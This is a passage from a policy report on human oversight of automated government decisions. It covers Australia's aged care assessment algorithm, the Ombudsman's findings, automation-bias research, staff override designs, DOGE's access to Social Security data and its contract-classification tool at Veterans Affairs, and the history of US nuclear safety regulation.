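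Assessors still control what goes into the software. HelloCare (2026) described a post in a Facebook group for home care workers in which an assessor said she adjusted her answers to get better results for clients. One post can't show how common this is, but Zouridis and colleagues found the same kind of hidden discretion in Dutch agencies. This is worse than an open override because nobody records a reason, and the false answers enter the data that the department uses to check and update the algorithm.

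### What the 2023 trial could show

In its talking points, the department anticipated being asked how anyone knows that the algorithm gives the right result without the assessor's clinical judgement. The suggested answer began with data from more than 22,000 assessments in a three-month trial that started in April 2023. The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review them.

Taylor Fry considered whether the data was good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments without setting anyone's funding directly, a narrower task than the talking points suggest. It said its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It called the possibility that a person would still make the final decision "an important consideration" in its opinion. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a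 period before letting it affect funding.

The data had gaps too. Assessors used each of three instruments, two on incontinence and one on depression, with fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests until the department reminded them halfway through.

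Even complete answers wouldn't establish how much help a person needs. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best method is to record what care people at each level later receive and whether they do well. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. The algorithm therefore standardises expert judgement, which makes it harder to dismiss an assessor's disagreement as mere inconsistency. A panel that scores many cases may still be more consistent than one assessor who has just met a distressed family.

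### Why the review figures are not an error rate

An older person has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider her level. Liao reports 989 requests since the tool became compulsory, compared with 170 in 2024–25 under the old system. If the 989 requests came in the seven months to early June 2026, that is about ten times as many per month.

| Result by early June 2026 | Requests |
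|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Other or not stated | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The percentage of decisions changed depends heavily on which total is used. Reviewers changed the decision in 59% of the cases where they either affirmed or changed it, but in only 22% of all the requests they finalised. If assessors were completing about 200,000 assessments a year, as they did in 2024–25, the changed decisions were about 0.1% of all assessments.

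None of these figures measures the algorithm's error rate. As with the Michigan appeals, the people who ask for a review aren't typical, and others accept a low level because they are ill or don't know how the software reached it. A person may withdraw her request because someone has fixed the problem or she has given up. A changed decision may correct an answer that the assessor entered wrongly rather than a mistake by the algorithm.

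An affirmed decision is also ambiguous, because the reviewer presumably has to apply the same Rules. She may confirm that a person meets the criteria for level 3 without asking whether level 3 pays for enough care. To estimate the error rate, independent clinicians would have to assess a random sample of people without seeing the software's result.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the political response

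The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation of automated aged care assessments in April 2026, and two human rights commissioners supported it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In his report, published on 26 October, he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information didn't adequately explain how assessment answers became results, and he said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The department had published details of the classification algorithm on 6 October, but he said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a result.

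The department defended its testing by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of the legal framework.

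His findings concern the law, the explanations and the department's supervision. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how many people got a wrong result. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint from his report, made by the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Ageing Australia says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Such cases show the system can go badly wrong for some people, but not how often.

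UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports Anderson's finding that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required, or made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms in their contracts. Anderson still recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. It would have to find out who is qualified to override the system before it could safely give delegates that power.

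The Senate had already tried to restore the override by passing a bill on 2 July 2026, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the governing Labor party opposed the bill and that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a mechanism of his own. The bill has since stalled because it must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In November a Senate committee published an interim report whose 19 recommendations again included changing the law so that people can override the algorithms.

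The government prefers escalation. Assessors will be able to refer complex cases to the department, and a review route for exceptional circumstances should begin in January 2027. Anderson doubted that the referral procedure was enough. The government has also announced an independent review of how the algorithms set levels and priorities, which is due to report in the first half of 2027. It would have been more useful before the department removed the override. (These plans are separate from Australian proposals for a general law on automated decisions.)

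### When staff could correct the computer and didn't

Home care assessors in Australia may see an error but lack the power to correct it. In another Australian case, staff had the power to correct an error and evidence of it, but didn't look at that evidence for more than two months.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of a man it calls Mr D. He had asked Australia for protection and held a bridging visa, a temporary visa that covered him in the meantime. The Department of Home Affairs refused him protection, so he appealed to a tribunal. One division of the tribunal ruled in his favour and sent the case back to the department. Three months later, another division dealt with his family's part of the appeal and said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D himself, because the first division had already decided his case.

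The department's records on one man included the words "no jurisdiction" but not the reason. In October 2023 its software treated the entry as proof that he had never made a valid appeal, and cancelled his bridging visa. The cancellation was unlawful. His employer suspended him, and his family, including two children, lost its only income.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa. Staff told him to apply again. They refused the first application on the false ground that he had no pending protection claim. They refused the second because the cancellation had not been revoked, which the department itself had failed to do. When he complained, the department replied that "once a decision had been made on an application it cannot be reviewed" and told him to stop making new complaints. His third application succeeded.

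A person made the original mistake by entering an incomplete record. The software acted on it, and every official who then dealt with Mr D assumed the cancellation was correct. The Ombudsman found that the department had the information it needed and should have checked it and revoked the decision. When the department corrected the error, it didn't apologise or tell the family that they could claim compensation. It has since agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including a review of why the correction took so long.

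An override would not have helped Mr D unless someone also had a duty to open the tribunal's decision when his lawyer sent it.

### Do people catch the system's errors?

Governments often answer concerns about automated decisions by promising that a person will check them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for such checks. Some restrict decisions made by software alone. Others require that staff be free to override the result, or that their involvement be meaningful. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people generally can't meet them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He proposed that before adopting a system, an agency should have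 to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a technical fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child abuse hotline decide which calls the county should investigate, with the help of the risk score described earlier. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the information behind the score, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the software should have shown.

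The tool changed the staff's decisions, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had information besides the score. The study compares their decisions with the corrected score, which is only an estimate, so it can't show whether they were right about each child.

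A controlled experiment gives less reason for confidence in staff overrides. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Participants given a system that discriminated were just as likely to follow its recommendations as those given one designed to be fair. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also suggested a need for guidance on when to override.

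Wrong automated advice can mislead even trained experts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors, although both groups had been trained to use AI. The experiment was small, and a doctor who can examine a patient might notice more than one who reads a summary.

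People are also less likely to correct a system when doing so takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to mark an error, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

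Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, may only partly explain why staff defer to automated advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. If people defer to any official recommendation, replacing the software with a senior colleague would not make them more careful.

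These studies measured different tasks, so they don't give a single rate at which people catch errors. The Allegheny staff had their own source of information, while participants in an experiment usually see only what the researcher shows them. A home care assessor is closer to the Allegheny staff, because she has met the person and may have noticed the unwashed dishes or the husband who can no longer lift his wife. An official who sees only a screen is much less likely to catch an error, as Mr D's case suggests. The Michigan staff who relied on the same averaged wages as the software also fit this pattern.

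### Four ways to let staff disagree

An agency that wants to use what its staff know has four options. A free override lets the assessor change the system's result, and a second option lets her do so only if she records a reason. A one-way override lets her change the result only in the person's favour. The Senate's bill seems to be of this kind, because it would cover results that underestimate a person's needs or priority. The fourth option is for the assessor to escalate the case.

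In a hypothetical example, the software classifies 10,000 people and puts 1,000 of them one level too low and 500 one level too high. Assessors would spot 600 of the low results and 100 of the high ones, since few clients complain about getting too much. Assessors would also mistakenly raise 400 people whose level was right. Each level is worth $10,000 a year.

| Arrangement | People left too low | People left too high | Extra spending a year | Cases that wait for a second decision |
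|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Free override | 400 | 800 | $9.0 million | 0 |
| Override with reasons | 520 | 620 | $6.0 million | 0 |
| One-way override | 400 | 900 | $10.0 million | 0 |
| Escalation, open to every disagreement | 520 | 500 | $4.8 million | 1,100 |
| Escalation, open to one disagreement in ten | 952 | 500 | $0.5 million | 110 |

The third row assumes that having to give a reason deters 20% of the justified changes and 50% of the mistaken ones. The last two rows assume the person who receives the case accepts 80% of the justified changes and 20% of the mistaken ones.

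An unrestricted override greatly helps people assigned too low a level, but it makes total spending depend on how generous each assessor is. It also exposes assessors to pressure from families and from any employer who wants to please those families. If the budget is fixed, the extra $9 million must come from elsewhere in it, perhaps from people further down the queue.

Asking for reasons should help with both problems, because an assessor has to name something the software missed and her manager can compare her reasons with other people's. But the form has to be short. If it deterred half of all changes, good and bad alike, 700 people would remain too low and 650 too high, which is more errors than under a free override. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that this is a real risk for busy staff. The department's plan to follow up overrides through contract management is also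 a risk, because an employer that fears losing its contract may tell assessors to accept whatever the software produces.

The one-way override is attractive when too little help does more harm than too much. A person who can't shower safely may fall, while an agency that overpays for a cleaner can stop after the next review. People can also question a result without fear of making it worse. But the one-way override is the most expensive option in the table, and it doesn't let assessors correct results that are too high. It also works less well for priority than for funding, since moving one person up a queue moves others down, and nobody would be seen sooner if assessors raised the priority of everyone they visited.

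Escalation produces the fewest errors in the example if assessors can use it for every disagreement. A reviewer who sees cases from the whole country can be more consistent than hundreds of assessors, and feels less pressure from any one family. But escalation delays decisions for 1,100 people, some of whom are deteriorating quickly. The reviewer may also know the rules better than she knows home care, and she hasn't met the person. If she can check only whether the assessor entered the answers correctly, she will almost never change a result that the algorithm itself got wrong.

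The last row is the closest to a route reserved for exceptional circumstances. Only 48 of the 1,000 people whose level was too low get the right one, although the reviewer is as accurate as in the row above. How well the government's planned route works will therefore depend heavily on who may refer a case and what counts as exceptional. The reviewer also needs the power, which assessors now lack, to approve a level different from the algorithm's.

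For Australian home care, the best of these options for setting funding levels is probably to let assessors override the system if they give short reasons, and to have a second person check a random sample of both changed and unchanged results. The checks would reveal assessors who raise funding too readily or accept the system's results without enough thought. Escalation is better for setting priority, because someone has to compare the people in the queue. These recommendations assume that assessors are qualified, and the numbers in the table are invented, so a trial in a few regions could easily favour a different arrangement.

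None of the four corrects the algorithm. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how urgent the disease can be. Assessors with an override could have helped some of these people months earlier, one at a time. The department would also have seen from their recorded reasons that the same diagnosis kept coming up, if someone with permission to change the rule was reading them.

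## What happens when people without operational experience hold the controls?

An Australian home care assessor knows the person she is assessing but can't change the automated result. The opposite arrangement gives control to people who have never handled a case. This can easily happen with a separate oversight body, since its staff are independent partly because they come from outside the operational unit.

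The United States tried an extreme version of this in 2025. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team first led by Elon Musk, and placed its members inside federal agencies to look for waste and fraud. At the Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to about 70 million people, they soon did far more than check the agency's work.

### Approving a case you can't read

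*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can have the right to make a decision without actual influence over it. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes a project, but his boss may choose any project she likes. Both can put effort into learning what the projects would do. If the boss learns enough, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal, because some of the alternatives are disastrous and she can't tell which. In that case the subordinate has real authority over the decision, even though the boss keeps the formal authority to overrule him.

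An overseer who approves benefit stops is in the boss's position. In the hypothetical agency described earlier, operations passes 8,750 proposed stops a year, of which 200 are wrong. An overseer who can't follow a case file may approve them all, which makes her signature a formality. Or she may try to look independent by blocking a tenth at random. On average, she would then block 20 wrong stops and 855 right ones. If she blocked half, she would block 100 wrong stops and 4,275 right ones.

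A reviewer who can't tell which proposed payment stops are wrong will allow about 43 overpayments for every wrong stop she prevents. That ratio stays the same however many stops she blocks, because it reflects the mix of files on her desk. If a wrong stop does less than 43 times the harm of an overpayment, she should approve every stop, and if it does more, she should block them all. Reading the files helps only if it lets her distinguish some of the wrong stops from the right ones.

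A better-informed boss also gives her subordinate less reason to investigate, because his research affects the outcome only when she hasn't learned enough to decide for herself. If an overseer settles 60% of cases on her own reading, the operational unit's work matters in only the other 40%. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should sometimes hand over formal authority, especially when the subordinate wants much the same thing as she does.

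In the model, the boss always knows when she is uninformed. But a newcomer to an agency may misread its data, feel sure of her answer and see no reason to defer to anyone.

### What a newcomer may not know

People without operational experience can misread what a data field means. The Numident, Social Security's master file of everyone who has applied for a number, is not a payment file, and a blank death date in it means only that nobody has recorded a death. In February 2025 Musk posted a table of more than 15 million people over 110 whom the file did not mark as dead, and joked that vampires were collecting benefits. The agency's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, said these people were "not necessarily receiving benefits". Trump repeated the claim to Congress two weeks later, according to *Trump Administration, DOGE Activities Risk SSA Operations and Security of Personal Data*, a critical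 account by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a policy institute.

Newcomers also don't know which odd-looking records are normal. Tiffany Flick, the Social Security Administration's former acting chief of staff, gave an example under oath in *AFL-CIO vs SSA* (Flick, 2025), a lawsuit over DOGE's access to the agency's data. She said DOGE was concerned that several benefits were going out under a single Social Security number. This is normal, because a worker's spouse and children can all claim on the worker's record, so a search for duplicates would have found ordinary families.

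When the Numident wrongly records a living person as dead, the death date passes automatically to the Death Master File, which banks, businesses and other government bodies use. Her accounts freeze, her benefits stop and she can no longer work legally. To undo this, she has to go to a field office and prove that she is alive, which staff call being "resurrected". Jeremiah Schofield, an executive with 25 years at the agency, described this in a disclosure that two Democratic senators released in June 2026 through the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026).

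Someone without operational experience can learn what a data field means from a good one-hour briefing. Learning which oddities are normal takes longer, because staff pick up much of that by handling cases. The effects of changing a record are the hardest to learn from headquarters, because they appear in banks, payroll offices and waiting rooms.

### How DOGE got access at Social Security

A judge's opinion in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (FindLaw) summarises Flick's account of the first weeks. Michael Russo became chief information officer on 3 February 2025 and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), introduced himself as a DOGE representative. He wanted the agency to give a DOGE software engineer, Akash Bobba, access to its data within days.

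Flick offered a read-only copy of the Numident with the names removed, in a closed environment (a sandbox). Similarly, the agency's auditors start with anonymous data and see named records only for cases that look suspicious. But staff had prepared Bobba's file in a hurry, and it had faults. Russo did not wait for a corrected copy. He and other DOGE officials demanded full access to the data warehouse, including the payment files, and Russo also wanted the source code.

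Michelle King, the acting commissioner, asked why the work required this access and got no answer. On 16 February the White House replaced her with Dudek, and Flick retired. Flick understood that Dudek then gave the DOGE team the access.

Flick said that only 30 to 40 of the agency's roughly 57,000 employees had such broad access. In her declaration, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawsuit outlines how DOGE pushed for access to Social Security systems* (2025), she added that the agency generally did not give even its best experts full access to every system. This limit was meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised changes. Bobba's inexperience was therefore only part of Flick's objection, because separation of duties would also have ruled out full access for an employee with thirty years' experience.

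The government disputed that the access was improper. Russo told the court under oath that the team's overall goal was to detect fraud and waste and recommend action. The Independent reported that the White House described DOGE's sole mission as finding waste, fraud and abuse. The team's appointment papers did list expertise, but in programming, data systems and private equity investment.

Judge Ellen Hollander invited Dudek to explain in court why the projects needed records that identified people, but he did not come. On 20 March she temporarily barred most of DOGE's access, finding that it was on a "fishing expedition", and in April she issued a longer injunction. Both rulings were preliminary and based on written evidence. The Supreme Court later suspended the injunction, according to Democracy Forward, which represents the plaintiffs.

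### Who approved the copied file

Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without following security procedures. *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026) reports that the request for the transfer came from a former DOGE employee at the agency. In a disclosure that recounts Borges's allegation second-hand, Schofield says Russo approved the transfer immediately although staff had identified it as high risk. The agency responded to Borges in 2025 that the data was in a long-standing environment walled off from the internet and that it knew of no breach.

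If Borges is right, the agency required approval for access and someone gave it, but the person asking and the person approving both came from DOGE. A 2025 report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee describes the same pattern at three agencies, where DOGE associates took senior technology posts and then approved their colleagues' access. Officials at all three could not or would not say who was in charge.

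The committee's Democratic minority staff wrote that report, partly from whistleblowers' accounts, so it presents one side's case. It also cites an internal Social Security assessment that put the likelihood of a catastrophic breach at 35% to 65%. A range that wide is probably a category on a risk scale, and the assessment doesn't establish that a breach occurred.

### Marking living people as dead

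Schofield's disclosure covers three attempts to add death dates to the Numident. The first concerned more than three million people who would have been older than about 115. Schofield told the DOGE team that none of them was being paid, so adding the dates would save nothing, but the team insisted. Career staff screened the records to protect anyone who might be alive. They planned a test run, then a wait of two to four weeks to see whether living people turned up at field offices, but Dudek told them not to wait. The dates were invented, though the people were almost certainly dead, and Schofield says he let the change go ahead because he feared for his job.

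In April 2025 Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, asked the Social Security Administration to stop suspected terrorists and convicted criminals who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. Her department supplied more than 6,000 names. Schofield's office refused after the agency's lawyers agreed that recording deaths without evidence would be illegal.

Technical staff entered the deaths anyway. Schofield alleges that Scott Coulter, who had moved from the DOGE team to become chief information officer, ordered them to do it and said the White House was calling him about the list. Operations could refuse to make the change but could not stop another office from making it. Schofield's team found out when field offices asked what to do about living people who were recorded as having died on 8 March.

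The White House publicly defended the action, saying the people were on a terrorism watchlist or had FBI criminal records. The Washington Post, quoted in the disclosure, found a 13-year-old on the list, and staff who checked some of the youngest people found no sign of crimes. Months later someone removed all the death dates, but Schofield doesn't know who ordered it.

A second list from the Department of Homeland Security had 2.7 million names. One of Schofield's colleagues checked 25 at random, and 23 appeared to be citizens or others living in the country lawfully. If those 23 were lawful, the share across the whole list is very likely above 74%, or about two million people, even allowing for the small sample.

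Schofield's colleagues knew the system well enough to propose a special code that would require people to visit an office but would not freeze their bank accounts. He thought even this would put inaccurate information in the file, but staff could have reversed it easily.

Schofield swore that he then heard Jon Koval, a former member of Social Security's DOGE team who had moved to Homeland Security, explain over speakerphone the purpose of marking people as dead. Koval allegedly said that these people would either leave the country or be detained after they went to an office for help. The senators asked Koval to respond to this account by 18 June 2026. As far as Schofield knew when he retired in October 2025, the agency had not marked the 2.7 million people as dead.

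### What the government admitted

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court. The plaintiffs in *AFSCME v. SSA* attached the correction to a letter to the appeals court (Swift, 2026). The correction contains the government's own admissions, so it carries more weight than the whistleblowers' accounts.

| Date in 2025 | What the agency now says happened | What it doesn't know, or still maintains |
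|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A DOGE team member copied a senior DOGE adviser into an email with a locked file, which probably held about 1,000 people's names and addresses | Whether the adviser had the password |
| 7 to 17 March | Team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside server that the agency had not approved | What they shared, and whether it is still there |
| 24 March | A team member searched the Numident, four days after the court order | Access ended at about noon, before the agency certified that it had complied |
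| 24 March | A team member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a group that wanted to overturn election results in some states | The agency has seen no evidence that it shared data with the group |
| 9 April to 11 June | A team member had a call centre login that could open personal records | Whether the person opened any |

Vladeck, a law professor, counts six material misrepresentations in the government's statements to the court. The agency says it believed its statements were true when it made them, and describes the team's actions as "potentially" outside its policy or the court order. It referred two possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees, to another watchdog.

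In March 2025 the agency assured the court that it monitored its network continuously and tracked all access. It did not learn of the voter agreement until November, during an unrelated review.

In a further, unproven allegation, an anonymous complainant says a former DOGE engineer claimed to have kept copies of two databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. Fowler and colleagues report that in March 2026 the agency's inspector general was reviewing a complaint about misuse of data. The agency says the allegation is untrue and that the former employee and the company involved have denied it.

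### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, provides a clearer example of missing knowledge. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no experience of health care or government, built a tool to find contracts the department could cancel. Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025) examined the tool's code for ProPublica in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*.

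The tool used a language model to classify each contract as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, or not, based on roughly the first 2,500 words. The instructions protected direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, and marked for cancellation any work several layers removed from veterans' care and any service that the department's own employees could easily take over. The model had no information about which employees the department had or could hire.

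One automated tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone could have caught that error by opening a few of the contracts.

The rule about layers was a different sort of mistake, because the software could apply it perfectly and still produce bad recommendations. The journalists found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments. That work is far from the bedside, but the research stops if the machine breaks. People who work in a hospital would probably know this, but the first few pages of a maintenance contract might not mention it.

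The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, so the tool may not have caused any particular cancellation. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend simply acting on his code's output. The safeguard was therefore the staff reviewers, who would have needed enough time to question the tool's choices on a list of 2,000 contracts.

### What insiders stop noticing

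Still, long experience does not guarantee that staff can reliably judge their own systems. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) criticise DOGE's mass layoffs and untested AI, but they are just as blunt about how agencies performed before then. In 2023 American agencies handled nearly half of their refusals of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice. For much of 2020, more than a third of people who claimed unemployment benefits waited over a month for them. Experienced public employees ran those programmes, though often with too few staff and very old technology.

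People who work with a fault every day can come to regard it as normal, as NASA's managers did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They may also share targets that the fault helps them meet, or want to protect the colleague who introduced it. In Robodebt, the experienced managers defended the scheme. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, outside lawyers working on another matter noticed a fault that the department had missed for more than a year.

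The blank death dates are a mild example. Social Security's inspector general had reported on them since at least 2015. Management accepted the missing dates because the people listed were not being paid and wrong entries could hurt someone. That was reasonable as far as benefits were concerned, but a blank date can make a dead person's number look usable to a bank or an employer. DOGE misunderstood and exaggerated the problem, but it pushed the agency to deal with it.

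Ho and colleagues offer a better model of an outsider. They tested the chatbots that states use to answer questions about benefits, and found weaknesses in systems that few people had examined. They didn't need power over any agency to do this. One of the four had worked for years at Colorado's unemployment agency, so the team knew what claimants might ask and how a wrong answer could harm them.

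### Research on experience and turnover

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) found that federal programmes run by political appointees received lower management grades from the George W. Bush administration than those run by career officials. The appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither was related to performance, while experience in the bureau and time in the job were. Appointees may have been given harder programmes to run, which would explain part of the gap. Favouritism in the grading probably doesn't explain the gap, since the president's own budget office awarded the grades.

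*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) makes a fairer comparison by studying Brazilian schools after very close mayoral elections, where chance largely decided which party won. When a new party took over, it replaced more school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. There was no similar fall in local schools that the mayor did not control. The effect is small, but it suggests that replacing many people at once does damage even if the newcomers are no worse than the people they replace.

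Managers who are new to an office can also improve it. In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) followed managers who moved between offices of Italy's social security agency. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by about 10%. These managers already knew the agency's work, so the finding supports rotating staff much more than bringing in outsiders.

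All three studies concern people who run a service. Someone who only approves releases may need less operational knowledge than a manager, but none of the studies measures how much less. The Allegheny hotline staff resisted faulty risk scores, which suggests that the key requirement is a source of information besides the screen.

### Was inexperience the cause?

Inexperience explains the first misreading of the death dates, but not why the claim persisted. Dudek corrected it within days, and the president repeated it anyway. Dudek, who cancelled the waiting period after the test run, was also an experienced career official who had worked on fraud detection at the agency.

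Inexperience explains even less about the 6,000 immigrants recorded as dead. Everyone involved knew that they were alive. Noem's request was meant to cut them off from banks and employers, and a false death date does that very effectively. Someone who understood those consequences could want the entry because of them, so more training would not have protected anyone. The cause was political direction, and officials who had studied the rules for decades could slow it only until someone went around them.

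Haste caused some of the damage, separately from inexperience. It led to the faulty sandbox file, which was then used to argue for full access, and it removed the pause after the test run. Experienced teams make the same mistakes under a deadline, as Robodebt's rushed approval showed.

Missing controls allowed the other problems. One office could enter thousands of deaths after another had refused, members of one team could approve each other's requests, and nobody noticed data going to an outside server. An expert with bad intentions could have exploited all of these gaps, probably more successfully.

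Hiring overseers with casework experience would therefore have prevented some of these failures, mainly the misread fields and the crude test for hospital contracts. For the others, the person's permissions matter more. A newcomer who can only delay a change does limited harm by misunderstanding it. If a newcomer had held up the three million death dates for a month, the delay would have cost almost nothing, because none of those people was being paid.

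## What have safety regulators learned from separating oversight from operations?

Safety regulators have argued since the 1950s about whether to separate oversight from operations, while benefits agencies have only recently begun to argue about who should check their software. The US government has several times moved oversight away from the people who run or promote a dangerous activity, usually after an accident. This often made the overseer more independent, but an independent overseer can still lack money, information, expertise or the power to stop work.

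### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1961 it tried to separate the two jobs internally by moving its safety staff out from under the general manager and giving them their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both jobs, and they controlled the research budget.

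According to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, companies in the late 1960s were planning reactors so large that a melting core might break through the containment building. Safety then depended on emergency cooling, which floods the core if a pipe breaks, but nobody had tested it properly. The AEC diverted money from research on emergency cooling to the fast breeder reactor, a new design that it hoped would supply almost unlimited energy. The agency's safety staff and expert advisers complained without success.

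In late 1970 and early 1971 some small preliminary tests went badly. Researchers heated a simulated core nine inches long (a real one was twelve feet), let the cooling water escape, then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests didn't prove that emergency cooling would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The agency was under pressure to license plants faster and was asking the president to support the breeder reactor.

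The safety staff had enough expertise to ask the right question, but they didn't control the funding to answer it or decide who would hear the answer.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave its two jobs, promoting and regulating nuclear power, to separate agencies. According to *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted this. Critics thought the AEC was too close to the industry, while President Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. The NRC opened in January 1975.

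### Three Mile Island, four years later

The NRC had the final say on safety, and officials who wanted more reactors could no longer easily overrule it. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant escaped from the reactor. The control panel didn't show this clearly, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

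In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" had survived the split. The NRC concentrated on licensing new plants and gave less attention to those already running. It relied heavily on the industry's own records, and its inspectors often made no independent evaluation. If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license a plant without solving it.

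The NRC also collected vast numbers of reports from plants but had no systematic way to look for patterns in them. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The operators at Three Mile Island never got a warning about it.

The NRC's rules barred the commissioners from discussing issues in licensing cases with some of their key staff, much as the Administrative Procedure Act keeps investigators away from judges. The presidential commission thought the NRC applied these rules more strictly than necessary, which made the agency harder to manage.

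After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC put much more emphasis on operator training, on small failures that can grow, and on plants' operating histories. The United States has had no serious nuclear accident since then, and many experts credit strict regulation and a strong safety culture, according to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. It is hard to tell how much the 1974 split contributed, because the biggest changes in the NRC's methods came after the accident and the country has built few reactors in recent decades.

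Separating a regulator from an industry's promoters does not protect it from the president either. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) uses "vertical structure" for a regulator's ties to the politicians above it, which can stay the same when an agency splits in two. In June 2025 President Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who had spoken out for the agency's independence, the first such dismissal in its history. ProPublica counted more than 400 people who had left the agency since Trump took office, many of them experienced safety staff. It also obtained records of a meeting at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had entered government with DOGE, told Energy Department officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, maintains that the agency is still independent, according to Mondaq's *Navigating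 Nuclear* (2026).

### Offshore drilling: divided in 2011, reunited in 2026

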